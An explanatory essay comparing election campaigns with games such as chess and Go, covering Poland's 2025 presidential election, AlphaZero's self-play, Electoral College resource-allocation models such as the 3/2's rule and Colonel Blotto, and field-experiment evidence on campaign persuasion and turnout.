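# Election Campaigns as Contests with a Defined Victory, and What AI Changes in Them

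## Elections as contests with fixed rules and a final count

An election campaign is an organized effort to win votes for a candidate, a party or one side of a referendum before a set date. Like a game, it has a win condition, a rule set beforehand that determines who wins and when the contest is over. Computer programs overtook the best human players of chess and Go, two games with very clear win conditions, years before they could hold a conversation, so elections are a natural place to look for an early AI advantage in politics.

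Poland's 2025 presidential election is a typical example. On 15 January, the speaker of the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, called the vote for 18 May. ODIHR (2025), the office that observes elections for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, sets out the rules in its final report. Citizens aged 18 or over could vote unless a court had deprived them of the right. Thirteen candidates qualified, each with at least 100,000 valid signatures. A ballot counted only if it bore two intersecting lines in the square beside a candidate's name. The country was a single constituency. A candidate with more than half of the valid votes would win outright. Otherwise, the top two would meet in a runoff two weeks later, and the one with more votes would become president.

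No candidate came close to a majority in the first round. Rafał Trzaskowski, backed by the governing coalition, took 31.36% and Karol Nawrocki, the opposition's candidate, took 29.54%. For the runoff on 1 June, 29,363,722 people were registered to vote. Nawrocki won 10,606,877 votes (50.89%) to Trzaskowski's 10,237,286 (49.11%). The margin, which is the leader's votes minus the runner-up's as a share of votes cast, was about 1.8%. The election commission announced the result at 8:25 the next morning, and Trzaskowski conceded that day. On 1 July, a Supreme Court chamber whose legitimacy was disputed confirmed the result.

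A concession is also part of an election, although counting rules cannot make a loser concede. In *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski (2014) lists the steps from platforms and votes to a winner who enters office unimpeded. His best-known line is that democracy "is a system in which parties lose elections," which Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* explains for general readers. A winner has legitimacy when losers, officials and the public accept that the winner has the right to govern.

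Keeping a governing coalition together is a different kind of contest from an election. Prime Minister Donald Tusk's coalition came to power after the October 2023 parliamentary elections with 248 seats, split among three partners. After Trzaskowski's defeat, Tusk asked the Sejm for a vote of confidence and won it on 11 June 2025 by 243 to 210. The coalition faced another test seventeen months later, when the Sejm voted 242 to 200 against a motion to replace the government, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nie będzie zmiany premiera. Wniosek o wotum wobec rządu Tuska upadło* (2026).

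Each of those votes had a date, a list of voters and a counting rule, which the struggle around them lacks. A won vote shows only that the coalition has held so far; a partner can leave the following week, and a hostile president can block the government's bills, as Nawrocki's predecessor did with several. What counts as winning is also unclear, since a partner that keeps the government in power but becomes less popular for it may have lost. ECPS's *Professor Przeworski*, an interview published by a research centre on populism, similarly presents elections as a way of processing conflicts that leaves many of the underlying disagreements unresolved.

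### Why programs overtook people at chess and Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. The game has about 10^170 possible positions, more than there are atoms in the universe, so no computer can check them all. But in 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, who held 18 world titles, by four games to one. In his Nobel lecture, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2024) said that AI suits problems with a huge number of combinations to search, a clear objective to measure progress against, and either a lot of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. A simulator is a model of a contest in which moves can be tried without playing for real.

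A later DeepMind program, AlphaZero, shows how these conditions work together. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how the program started with the rules of chess and almost nothing else. It had no human games to copy and no table of what each piece is worth. Its central component is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. The network takes in a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and a value *v*, a forecast of how the game will end.

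During training, the program plays both sides. Before each move, it looks ahead along 800 lines of play, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet explored much, and then chooses among the moves it examined most. When the game ends, the rules determine a score *z* of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. The training procedure then adjusts the network to shrink (*z* − *v*)², the squared gap between result and forecast, and to bring its move probabilities closer to what the search found. The next games start with this slightly better network. Learning from a score rather than from examples of good play is called reinforcement learning.

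The rules of chess determine which position follows from each move, when a game has ended, and who has won. No person has to judge anything, so AlphaZero can practise as fast as its hardware allows. Using 5,000 specialized chips, it played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, or roughly 1,400 a second, and 21 million games of Go in 34 hours. After four hours of chess training, it outperformed Stockfish, a champion chess program that played far above human level. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

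IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion in 1997 without self-play, relying on fast search and rules of thumb written by human experts. But it too could work out exactly what position each move would produce.

AlphaZero's skill is also limited to the rules it trained under. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. The rules a campaign faces differ between countries, and often between offices in the same country.

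AI can be useful without a game to practise on. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, get most of their knowledge by predicting the next piece of text in enormous collections of human writing, with no opponent and no score for winning. Conversational AI, a language model that exchanges messages with a person, can therefore argue for a candidate without having practised an election. Chess and Go show only that a program can surpass the best human players without human guidance when it can easily practise on an exact copy of the real contest.

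### Goal, feedback, simulation and control

Chess has a clear goal, frequent feedback, an exact simulator and a high degree of control over the outcome. A contest can have a clear winner and lack the other three, but this is easy to overlook in chess because it has all four.

| Property | Chess or Go | An election campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | Yes. The rules score every finished game. | Yes. The counting rule picks the winner. |
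| Frequent feedback | Yes. A program can finish over a thousand games a second. | Little. The count comes once every few years, with polls in between. |
| Ability to simulate | Exact | Rough at best. Nobody can replay the same electorate. |
| Control over the outcome | High. Only two players move, and both must choose from known moves. | Low. Millions of voters decide, and many others try to influence them. |

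Feedback in chess also arrives late. AlphaZero learned its score only when a game ended, but it played enough games to make up for the delay. Przeworski based his analysis on a little over 3,000 elections held worldwide since 1788, and AlphaZero played about that many games of chess every two or three seconds. The rules, parties and voters also changed from one election to the next, so the elections were not repeats of the same contest.

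Between elections, a campaign has to rely on proxy outcomes, which are measurable stand-ins for the election result. Polls are the usual choice, and they can mislead up to the last moment. When voting ended in Poland at 9 p.m. on 1 June, the first exit poll put the eventual loser ahead on 50.3%, with an error of around 2 percentage points, according to Notes from Poland's *Right-wing opposition candidate Nawrocki wins Polish presidential election* (2025). Later versions that included some official results put the winner, Nawrocki, on 50.7%. Neither campaign could have learned, even from an accurate poll, which of its speeches, advertisements and visits had moved voters.

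The lack of a simulator is harder to make up for. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman note that a chess program chooses from a small set of legal moves and can go back to an earlier position and try another. Neither is possible in the real world. They add that when a reward comes only after a long chain of steps, each of which may lead to a dead end, the chance of a useful signal falls exponentially with the length of the chain. If each step has a one-in-ten chance of failure, about 35% of ten-step attempts reach the end, but only about 0.5% of fifty-step attempts do. Successful political campaigns in several countries are among their examples of what very long-range planning might involve.

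More capable AI may well cope with longer chains than Barak and Edelman expected, but it still cannot rerun Poland's campaign of early 2025 with the same voters and a different slogan. A campaign can test slogans on a model of the voters, but the value of the test depends on how closely the model matches them.

The comparison with games is most misleading about how much the contestants control. A chess position depends only on the two players' moves. A candidate chooses what to say and where to spend money, but the voters decide the result, so even a perfectly run campaign can lose. In Poland, 39% of first-round voters had chosen someone who did not reach the runoff, and neither finalist could decide where those people would go. ODIHR also describes public officials who campaigned for candidates, broadcasters that took sides, Facebook advertisements of unclear origin, and a debate shaped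 partly by the war in neighbouring Ukraine.

### Votes, effects and experiments

Campaigns add votes mainly through persuasion, which means changing which candidate or position a person supports, and mobilization, which means getting existing supporters to vote or act. In a two-candidate runoff, persuading one of the rival's voters to switch changes the margin as much as mobilizing two supporters, because the rival also loses a vote. Trzaskowski would have won if 184,796 of Nawrocki's voters had switched to him. To win by mobilization alone, he would have needed 369,592 more supporters from among the roughly 8.3 million registered voters who did not vote. These totals don't show which would have been easier.

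Researchers report the effects of campaigning in percentage points, the unit of difference between two percentages. A rise from 40% to 42% is an increase of two percentage points, and of 5% in the number of supporters. Forecasters use win probability, the chance that a candidate or party meets the win condition, given the information available at the time. This can differ greatly from the expected vote share. A candidate whom reliable polls put at 55% on the eve of a runoff has a win probability close to 100%.

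It is hard to tell whether a message changed anyone's vote, because campaigns choose whom to approach. If canvassers mostly visit likely supporters, those people will vote for the candidate at a high rate whether or not the visits had any effect. A randomized experiment avoids this problem by assigning people to a treatment or comparison group by chance. The two groups then start out alike on average, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the treatment.

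In a survey experiment, recruited participants see a message and then answer questions, often within minutes. A field experiment takes place in a real campaign, among people who didn't sign up to be studied. The two differ largely in whether people receive the message at all, since survey participants have agreed to look at it, while real voters may throw away the leaflet or not answer the phone. Field experiments can also use better outcome measures than survey answers, especially in the United States, where public records show who voted, though not for whom. Most of the evidence on campaigning comes from the United States and may not apply to countries with different parties, rules and habits.

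### From winning an election to strategic advantage

A strategic advantage is a lasting ability to get one's way against capable opponents. Campaign software that rivals copy before the next election does not provide one. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the extreme case a *decisive* strategic advantage, which he defined as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination" (quoted in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, 2023). That paper adopts a narrower meaning instead, in which the leading side has an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. This meaning suits chess better than politics, because nobody can list all the possible moves in politics.

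Writers on national security apply the term to states as well as to AI systems. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought in which sufficiently advanced AI gives its owner new weapons and defences, and so a decisive advantage over every other country. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question whether a national AI project could gain the same advantage through propaganda, manipulation and persuasion, without physical force, cyberattacks or economic power.

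Winning one election falls far short of any of this. Poland's president, for example, serves five years, for at most two terms, alongside a government that answers to parliament. An organization that could use AI to win election after election, against opponents with good tools of their own, would have a strategic advantage. That advantage would not necessarily be decisive, because armies, courts and other countries would remain outside the organization's control. Even an advantage that isn't decisive can do great good or harm.

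Like chess, and unlike the struggle to hold a coalition together, elections have a clear win condition. But campaigns mostly lack the feedback, simulation and control that helped programs master chess. This leaves open whether a clear win condition alone makes an AI advantage more likely or makes it come earlier.

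## How the counting rule decides where votes are worth winning

A campaign needs to know how officials will count votes before it can decide where to seek them. In a Polish presidential election, a vote adds the same amount to a candidate's total whether it comes from Warsaw or a mountain village. A candidate for president of the United States needs 270 of the 538 votes in the Electoral College to win. Each state has between 3 and 54 of these electoral votes, and Washington, D.C., has 3. Everywhere except Maine and Nebraska, the candidate with the most votes in a state takes all of its electoral votes, however small the lead.

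In 2016, Donald Trump received 2.9 million fewer votes than Hillary Clinton but won the Electoral College by 304 to 227, as the political scientist Christopher Devine notes. In *Inversions in US Presidential Elections*, Geruso, Spears and Talesara (2019) estimate that the popular-vote winner loses about 40% of the time when the national margin is within one percentage point. Clinton might still have lost a direct national vote. In *The Electoral College*, the economist David Strömberg (2024) points out that a different rule would have changed the candidates' strategies and the turnout in each state, and so the popular vote itself.

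"Win the election" becomes something a campaign can calculate with only when the counting rule is known. The calculation starts with a single race.

### The chance of winning one race

Let *m* be a candidate's expected margin in percentage points, negative if the candidate is behind, and let σ be the uncertainty about it, measured as a standard deviation. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then

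win probability = Φ(*m*/σ)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

Suppose σ is 4 points. One extra point of margin raises a tied candidate's win probability from 50% to Φ(0.25), or about 60%. The same point raises it from 2.3% to only 4.0% for a candidate who trails by 8, and from 97.7% to 98.8% for one who leads by 8. The extra point adds nearly six times as much win probability for the tied candidate as for the trailing one.

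Professional forecasts use more complicated models but can give similar results. At one point in 2024, Kamala Harris trailed by 3.3 points in Florida, and the forecasting site Silver Bulletin gave her a 21% chance of winning the state. The formula with σ = 4 gives 20%.

Uncertainty is usually larger earlier in a campaign. With σ = 8, an extra point raises the chance of winning the tied race from 50% to only 55%, and the chance of winning the race where the campaign trails by 8 points from 15.9% to 19.1%. The gap between the two gains is now much smaller, so a campaign with poor information has less reason to concentrate its effort until better polling makes it safer to ignore most places.

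In a race with a million votes, one point of margin is 10,000 votes. A campaign can gain that point by persuading 5,000 of the rival's voters, since each switch changes the margin by two votes, or by mobilizing roughly 10,000 more supporters.

### Vote share, seats and majorities

A party competing for a legislature fights many such races at once. It could aim for the largest vote share, the most seats on average, or the best chance of a majority. Snyder (1989), in *Election Goals and the Allocation of Campaign Resources*, modelled two-party competition and found that the last two aims can lead parties to behave in qualitatively different ways.

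Suppose, for example, that three districts of equal size elect one member each. The three results are independent, and σ is 4 points in each district. A party is tied in one district and trails by 4 points in the other two. It has the resources to add one point to its margin in one district.

| Where the extra point goes | Overall margin | Expected seats | Chance of a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
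| Nowhere | −2.67 | 0.82 | 15.9% |
| The tied district | −2.33 | 0.92 | 18.5% |
| A district where the party trails | −2.33 | 0.89 | 19.3% |

A party that cares only about its vote share can use the point in any district. To win more seats on average, it should choose the tied district, but to win a majority, it should choose a district where it is behind.

The party needs two seats out of three, so a district decides who has the majority only when the party wins exactly one of the other two. Political scientists call such a district pivotal. The tied district has a 27% chance of being pivotal, since the party will probably lose both of the others. Each district where the party trails has a 50% chance. An extra point in a trailing district adds less to the chance of winning the seat (6.8 percentage points, compared with 9.9 in the tied district), but that seat is much more likely to decide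 the majority.

In a legislature with hundreds of seats, most districts are not close, and many of the close ones would change hands only after one party had already won a majority. A party that wants a majority therefore concentrates on the districts likely both to be close and to decide who gets the majority. When one party is ahead overall, it already holds or leads in many of these districts.

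American state parties seem to act on this when a majority is especially valuable. *The Cartographer's Pen is Mightier* examines contributions from 35 party organizations in 18 states during the 1998 and 2000 elections, when some legislatures were about to gain control over new district boundaries. In states where the legislature would have that control and either side could win a majority, parties strongly targeted seats held by the majority party. Parties in other states targeted those seats much less.

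### The 3/2's rule

The Electoral College also combines many separate races, but some states carry more electoral votes than others. Brams and Davis (1974), in *The 3/2's Rule in Presidential Campaigning*, asked how two candidates with equal budgets should divide their time and money among the states. In their model, committed voters split evenly in every state, so undecided voters determine who wins each one. Each undecided voter picks a candidate with a probability equal to that candidate's share of the spending in the state. The candidates try to maximize their expected electoral votes.

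Take a state with *v* electoral votes and a number of undecided voters proportional to *v*, in which each candidate spends an amount *d*. One candidate now adds a small amount ε:

1. Each undecided voter's chance of choosing that candidate rises from one half by about ε/4*d*. The candidate's expected lead in votes therefore grows in proportion to *v* × ε/*d*.
2. Chance variation in the lead grows only with the square root of the number of voters, so the probability of carrying the state rises in proportion to √*v* × ε/*d*.
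3. Carrying the state brings *v* electoral votes, so the expected gain is proportional to *v*^(3/2) × ε/*d*.

A candidate's allocation is best when an extra dollar brings the same gain in every state. This requires the resources spent in a state, *d*, to be proportional to *v*^(3/2), where *v* is the state's electoral votes. A state with four times the electoral votes of another should get eight times the resources, since 4^(3/2) = 8. Voters in the largest states are then up to three times as attractive to target as voters in the smallest. Under a direct popular vote, the same model makes spending proportional to the number of voters.

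Brams and Davis found that the rule explained the travel of presidential and vice-presidential candidates from 1960 to 1972 quite well. Later researchers tested it by estimating the exponent, where 1 means proportional spending and 1.5 matches the rule. Using records from Jimmy Carter's 1976 campaign, Bartels (1985), in *Resource Allocation In a Presidential Campaign*, found exponents of 1.64 for campaign trips and 1.70 for television and radio advertising. The exponents for money and staff for the state organizations were only 1.20 and 1.13.

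Bartels attributed the difference to what he called ornamental effort, meaning spending that keeps supporters happy or looks good to outsiders. Even advertising sometimes had this purpose. Carter's opponent, Gerald Ford, had given up on winning black voters, but his campaign still bought a few spots on black radio stations so that reporters could not write that it had given up.

Colantoni, Levesque and Ordeshook (1975), in *Campaign Resource Allocations Under the Electoral College*, argued that much of the apparent support for the 3/2's rule arose because large states also tended to be close. Candidates who went where the race was tight would have seemed to follow the rule. After accounting for closeness, they still found some bias toward large states in the competitive elections of 1960 and 1968, which they attributed to candidates replanning during a campaign and skipping some states entirely.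 Bartels's estimates also fell, to 1.30 for trips and 1.45 for advertising, when he accounted for closeness and several other differences between states.

In a 1975 comment, Brams and Davis replied that their model already implies closer results in large states. When many undecided voters choose independently, their choices average out, just as the share of heads is usually closer to half in 10,000 coin tosses than in 100. Their critics answered that the model also implies how large these margins should be, and that researchers should test this too.

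The model seriously underestimates how far a state's vote can swing. If a million undecided voters chose independently with even odds, the lead among them would typically be about 1,000 votes, or 0.1%. Real voters respond to the same news, economy and candidates, so whole states move together by several points.

The 2024 election shows what the rule leaves out. National Popular Vote, a group that campaigns for a direct vote, counted 262 campaign events that candidates held after the party conventions, 246 of them in the seven closest states. The table uses the rule to divide these events among the states. One column divides all 262 across the whole country, and the next divides the 246 among the seven closest states alone.

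| State | Electoral votes | 3/2's rule, all states | 3/2's rule, seven closest states | Actual events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 54 | 47 | – | 1 |
| Texas | 40 | 30 | – | 1 |
| Pennsylvania | 19 | 10 | 58 | 62 |
| North Carolina | 16 | 8 | 45 | 40 |
| Georgia | 16 | 8 | 45 | 27 |
| Michigan | 15 | 7 | 41 | 45 |
| Arizona | 11 | 4 | 26 | 20 |
| Wisconsin | 10 | 4 | 22 | 37 |
| Nevada | 6 | 2 | 10 | 15 |

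The rule fails badly when applied to every state, since it would send almost a fifth of all events to California, which the Democrats were certain to win. It fits fairly well among the seven closest states, although allocation in simple proportion to electoral votes would fit about equally well. A state's closeness seems to decide whether candidates visit at all, and its size influences how often they go.

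### States that are close and pivotal

In *How the Electoral College Influences Campaigns and Policy* (2008), Strömberg built closeness into the model from the start. His candidates maximize their probability of winning the presidency instead of their expected electoral votes. An early draft, *The Electoral College and Presidential Resource Allocation* (2001), describes the method, which starts with a forecast for each state based on polls, past votes and economic growth. The result can differ from the forecast because of a national swing, which moves every state together, or a surprise in one state. The model combines a candidate's chances in each state into the probability of winning a majority of electoral votes, then calculates how much that probability would change if the candidate campaigned more in a given state.

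The value of a visit to a state depends on the probability that the state is both pivotal and nearly tied in the same election. Strömberg checked this by simulating each contest from 1988 to 2000 a million times. In the simulations based on polls from September 2000, Florida, Michigan, Pennsylvania, California and Ohio were the states most likely to meet both conditions, but each did so only about 2% to 3% of the time.

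When one candidate leads nationally, a state where that candidate is somewhat ahead can be a better target than a state with tied polls. Suppose the national polls are 60–40. The trailing candidate can win only if the whole country swings toward them, and that swing would probably carry the tied state too. The state would then be safe for the trailing candidate in the elections where the national result was in doubt. With forecast errors of the size that Strömberg measured, both candidates should put the most effort into states where the leader is ahead by about 55–45. The three-district example gave a similar result for the trailing party, even without a national swing.

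The correlation between the visits that the model recommends and those that candidates made was about 0.9 in both 2000 and 2004, where 1 would be a perfect match. Part of this comes from candidates going to large states. Comparing visits per electoral vote removes most of that effect, and the correlation in 2000 was still 0.81. In earlier elections it was much lower, at 0.25 in 1988, 0.58 in 1992 and 0.12 in 1996.

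The two worst fits came in years when one candidate had a clear lead in September. Strömberg suggests that candidates in uneven races may care about things other than their chance of winning. Barry Goldwater, who lost the 1964 election heavily, may be an example. Brams and Davis cite a suggestion that some of his inner circle mainly wanted control of the Republican Party. Goldwater himself thought that 45% of the vote would strengthen the conservative cause, and a vote in a state he could not win counted toward that share as much as any other.

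The already small set of states worth visiting has shrunk. California and New York received 12% and 10% of visits in 1976, the highest shares of any states, and none in 2020. Strömberg's measure of inequality in visits per voter more than doubled between those elections. He attributes this to growing political differences between states and to better polls, which let candidates identify safe states early. The extra electoral votes that small states receive make almost no difference.

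Advertising money follows a similar pattern. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that almost four of every five dollars spent on the 2024 presidential election went to the seven closest states, including $578 million to Pennsylvania. A state can also quickly stop being a battleground. Ohio had 73 campaign events in 2012 and Florida had 71 in 2016, but neither had any in 2024.

Under a national popular vote, candidates would still favor some places over others, because some have more persuadable voters or cheaper advertising. Morales and Thraves (2020), in *On the Resource Allocation for Political Campaigns*, used another model to compare the Electoral College with a popular vote. When voters' loyalties were strong, candidates in the model concentrated on swing states under the Electoral College. Under a popular vote, they focused on large regions that leaned toward their opponent,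 where they had more votes to gain.

The Electoral College also makes small effects more likely to decide an election, if a campaign achieves them in the right states. Strömberg reports that an Electoral College election is about 40 times as likely as a national popular vote to be decided by a thousand votes or fewer. In 2020, Trump lost by seven million votes nationally, but a small shift in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin would have produced a tie in the Electoral College.

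### Colonel Blotto and the opponent's choices

The best way for a campaign to divide its resources also depends on what its rival does. The standard model is the Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel introduced in 1921. Two colonels secretly divide their soldiers among several battlefields. Whoever sends more soldiers to a battlefield wins it, and each colonel tries to win as many as possible.

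When two players each have six soldiers to divide among three battlefields, an even split of 2–2–2 loses two battlefields to 3–3–0. That plan loses two to 4–0–2, which loses two to 0–3–3. A player who can predict the opponent's plan can often beat it, so good players choose at random from a carefully weighted set of plans.

In an election, spending more in a state improves a candidate's chances but doesn't guarantee victory. *Fast, optimal, and dynamic electoral campaign budgeting by a generalized Colonel Blotto game* (Valles and Beaglehole, 2024) therefore gives each state its own rule for turning the two sides' resources into a probability of winning. The paper's program plays the game repeatedly as both sides, giving more weight to plans that would have done well in earlier rounds. In a version with 20 battlefields, 30 soldiers a side and no element of chance in who wins each battlefield,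 the program came close to the best strategy in about 18 seconds.

When the program played against an opponent who followed the 3/2's rule, it nearly abandoned one state of moderate value and used the freed resources to win more valuable ones. Brams and Davis had already noted that their solution was stable only against small changes. The program found similar responses to real campaigns. In 2008, the Republican ticket made 114 visits to nine battleground states and the Democratic ticket made 98. The program responded to the Republicans' actual visits by moving most of the Democrats' visits to four states, including three of the four with the most electoral votes.

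These results overstate what a real campaign could gain, because the program had a full list of its opponent's visits and the opponent could not respond. When both sides could adapt, dividing resources in proportion to electoral votes was often close to the best plan. The program also maximized expected electoral votes, so it did not account for which states were likely to be pivotal.

Blotto is much closer to chess than an election is, and a computer can practise it as AlphaZero practised chess. But someone must first give the program a number for how much a visit or an advertisement changes the chance of winning a state. That number has to come from evidence about voters, because the program cannot learn it by playing more games.

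### Proportional representation and coalitions

Many parliamentary elections also consist of separate district races. *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* (2020) names India and the United Kingdom as natural cases for a version of Blotto with more than two parties. Under proportional representation, parties receive seats roughly in line with their votes, so an extra vote helps almost equally wherever a party wins it, and parties have much less reason to concentrate on a few districts. The main exception is a party near the minimum vote share for entering parliament, because a small gain could take it from no seats to many.

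The counting rule gives each party a number of seats, but it often doesn't determine who governs. Law and Justice, Poland's ruling party at the time, finished first in the October 2023 parliamentary election, but Donald Tusk's three-partner coalition took office. If one of those partners had campaigned only to maximize its own seats, it might have taken votes mainly from the other two. This could have strengthened the party in bargaining over ministries without adding to the coalition's majority. It could even have eliminated that majority by pushing a partner below the minimum vote share needed to win seats.

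Parties can have mixed aims even when one of them is sure to win a majority. Bernhardt, Buisseret and Hidir (2018), in *The Race to the Base*, model two parties that want a majority but also care about their share of the seats. When neither has a large advantage, both compete for voters in the middle. If one has a moderate advantage, it stays in the middle while the weaker party turns to its own base to limit its losses. A campaign that seems poorly suited to winning a majority may therefore still help a party stay strong in opposition.

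## What advertising and personal contact do to votes and turnout

Once a campaign knows where votes matter most, it needs to know how many it can win there. Researchers study this mainly by running randomized experiments during real campaigns and by comparing official results in places that happened to get different amounts of campaigning. This work, nearly all of it American, suggests that campaigns find it very hard to change votes in well-known contests and somewhat easier to get supporters to the polls.

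### Persuasion close to a general election

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 49 American field experiments, nine of them their own. A few relied on natural comparisons instead of random assignment. The experiments covered door-to-door visits, phone calls, mail and, less thoroughly, television and online advertising. Real campaigns and political groups chose whom to contact and what to tell them.

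In the earlier experiments, contact during the last two months before a general election raised support for a candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well, ran from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that contact persuaded about one person in 800, and they thought the evidence could support one in 175 at most.

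Face-to-face conversation seemed more promising than mail, but the earlier experiments on it were too small to settle the matter. Kalla and Broockman therefore worked with Working America, a group that canvasses voters at home, during the 2015 and 2016 elections. Most of these experiments followed the same steps:

1. The group invited voters by mail to take online surveys on many subjects, so that participants would be less likely to connect the questions with a later visit.
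2. Canvassers visited the people who had answered. Once someone came to the door, the canvasser gave either a political message or a placebo message, according to a random assignment.
3. The group surveyed everyone its canvassers had reached and compared the answers of those who heard the two messages.

The placebo visits are useful because people who come to the door may differ from people who don't. Without them, researchers would have to compare two whole lists of voters, and the many people who never met a canvasser would obscure any effect.

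In the political conversations, canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and then described the candidates' records on it. With the new results included, the average effect of personal contact within two months of a general election was 0.58 points, with a confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

That range includes effects large enough to be useful. In a two-candidate race, a gain of 1.66 points in vote share changes the margin by 3.3 points. But the gain would apply only to people who had talked to a canvasser, and the vast majority of voters in these races had no other persuasive visit.

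Poor canvassing probably doesn't explain the result. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, the same group raised support for its candidate by about 11 points. In North Carolina in 2016, its visits raised turnout by nearly two points, more than such visits usually do.

Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that voters have little left to learn by the end of a general election campaign. The ballot shows each candidate's party, and the news has already covered the main arguments. Fewer Americans than in the past support one party while agreeing with the other on important issues, so a new fact about a candidate usually gives people another reason to vote as they already planned.

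### When contact does change votes

Kalla and Broockman describe two exceptions. One is that contact long before the election often works at first, but the effect wears off. They found four experiments that measured support more than once. The table shows the change in support for the candidate, in percentage points.

| Contest and method | Early contact, early survey | Early contact, later survey | Late contact, late survey |
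|---|---|---|---|
| State legislature, mail | +3.0 | −0.7 | +1.6 |
| Texas governor, television | +5.4 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| U.S. senator from Ohio, canvassing | +5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Washington state legislature, canvassing | +5.8 | +1.9 | Not tested |

All four early gains were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce results so large, but none of the later figures were. In Texas, the effect of the television advertisements disappeared within a week. An early success can therefore mislead a campaign, because the voters it persuaded may return to their earlier views and the same message may no longer work in the autumn.

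These effects don't always fade so fast. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, found that the effect of one short partisan article or video could last up to a week. They also wanted to know whether repeated exposure has a cumulative effect, but concluded that detecting one would require an unrealistic number of participants.

The other exception occurs when a candidate takes an unusually unpopular position and a campaign conducts an expensive search for voters who care about it. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to identify those who agreed with it. Many of them were unaware that the Republican senator did not consistently share their view. Mail that corrected this mistake moved these voters by 3.9 points, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 6.6. Few campaigns can copy this, because most voters don't answer surveys.

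In North Carolina in 2016, Working America left leaflets attacking the Republican governor over a law that restricted which bathrooms transgender people could use. The leaflets seemed to work with Black voters but backfired with white voters. The group had not expected this and learned it only by running an experiment. Kalla and Broockman warn that both results could be flukes, because any large set of experiments will produce a few impressive results by chance.

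Contact also seems to work better when the ballot gives no party labels. In votes on ballot measures, which decide a law or policy directly, the average effect was 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. The North Carolina canvassers also left leaflets about a nonpartisan race for the state supreme court, and support for their candidate rose by about 9 points. Their spoken arguments about the presidential race, made at the same doors, had no measurable effect. The leaflet result may be too high, because people often answered the survey at home and may have had the leaflet in front of them.

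The evidence on party primaries is weaker than Kalla and Broockman's summary suggests. Their average effect is 4.5 points, but the interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4. Individual results range from 0.4 points for automated phone calls to 42 points when one candidate went door to door.

### Advertisements tested one at a time

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned participants to watch either campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement, and then asked for their opinions. The average advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

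Coppock and colleagues found little sign that the average effect was small because large effects in opposite directions cancelled out, as might happen if an advertisement won over independents but annoyed the other party's supporters. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly, as did people inside and outside battleground states. Attacks worked about as well as positive messages. The effects on voting intentions varied between experiments, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. Most of that variation could be chance, but the data don't rule out that some advertisements are noticeably better than average.

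The candidate seems to matter more than the style of the message. *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small* (Broockman and Kalla 2023) reports four survey experiments with 113,742 participants during the 2020 campaign. In an interview for *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters* (Grossmann 2022), Kalla said that messages about Joe Biden, both for and against, moved the margin by about four points, while messages about Donald Trump moved it by only one and a half. Voters knew less about Biden than about Trump, even though Biden had been vice president for eight years.

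Broockman and Kalla tested two explanations for why persuasion fails. Voters may reject any information that counts against their own party, or they may already know so much that another fact changes little. The results gave some support to the second. Pro-Biden messages moved Republicans, including strong Republicans, toward him, and specific claims worked better than vague ones. The most effective pro-Biden message described how he had responded to Ebola as vice president and what he proposed to do about COVID-19.

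Kalla cautioned against treating the four points as a forecast of what a campaign could achieve, because participants answered almost immediately after reading a message. The comparison between the two candidates is more reliable because participants saw messages about both under the same conditions.

### Removing six weeks of social media advertising

Most experiments add one message to everything else that people see. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) instead replaced the political advertisements in some participants' feeds with other advertisements for the last six weeks of the 2020 presidential campaign. They worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, and the experiment included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users.

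The average Facebook user in the comparison group saw 23 political advertisements a week. Removing them had no detectable effect on turnout, votes, opinions of Trump, political knowledge or donations. It also had no detectable effect on how far apart the parties' supporters were or whether participants thought the election was fair. Allcott and colleagues could rule out turnout effects larger than about 0.7 points.

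One reason may be that few of the advertisements tried to persuade anyone who might change sides. By one classification, 46% of the presidential advertisements that participants saw asked for donations and only 26% aimed to persuade. Campaigns showed their advertisements mainly to their own supporters, and undecided voters saw fewer political advertisements than people who had made up their minds. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the advertisements campaigns ran, and campaigns could have a much larger effect using the same platforms.

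### Television advertising and official results

Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, used official results from the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012 rather than surveys of what people say they will do. Their method relies on the boundaries between media markets. Each American county belongs to a market, usually centered on a large city, and campaigns buy television time for a whole market at once. Two neighboring counties in the same state can therefore get very different amounts of political advertising only because they belong to different markets.

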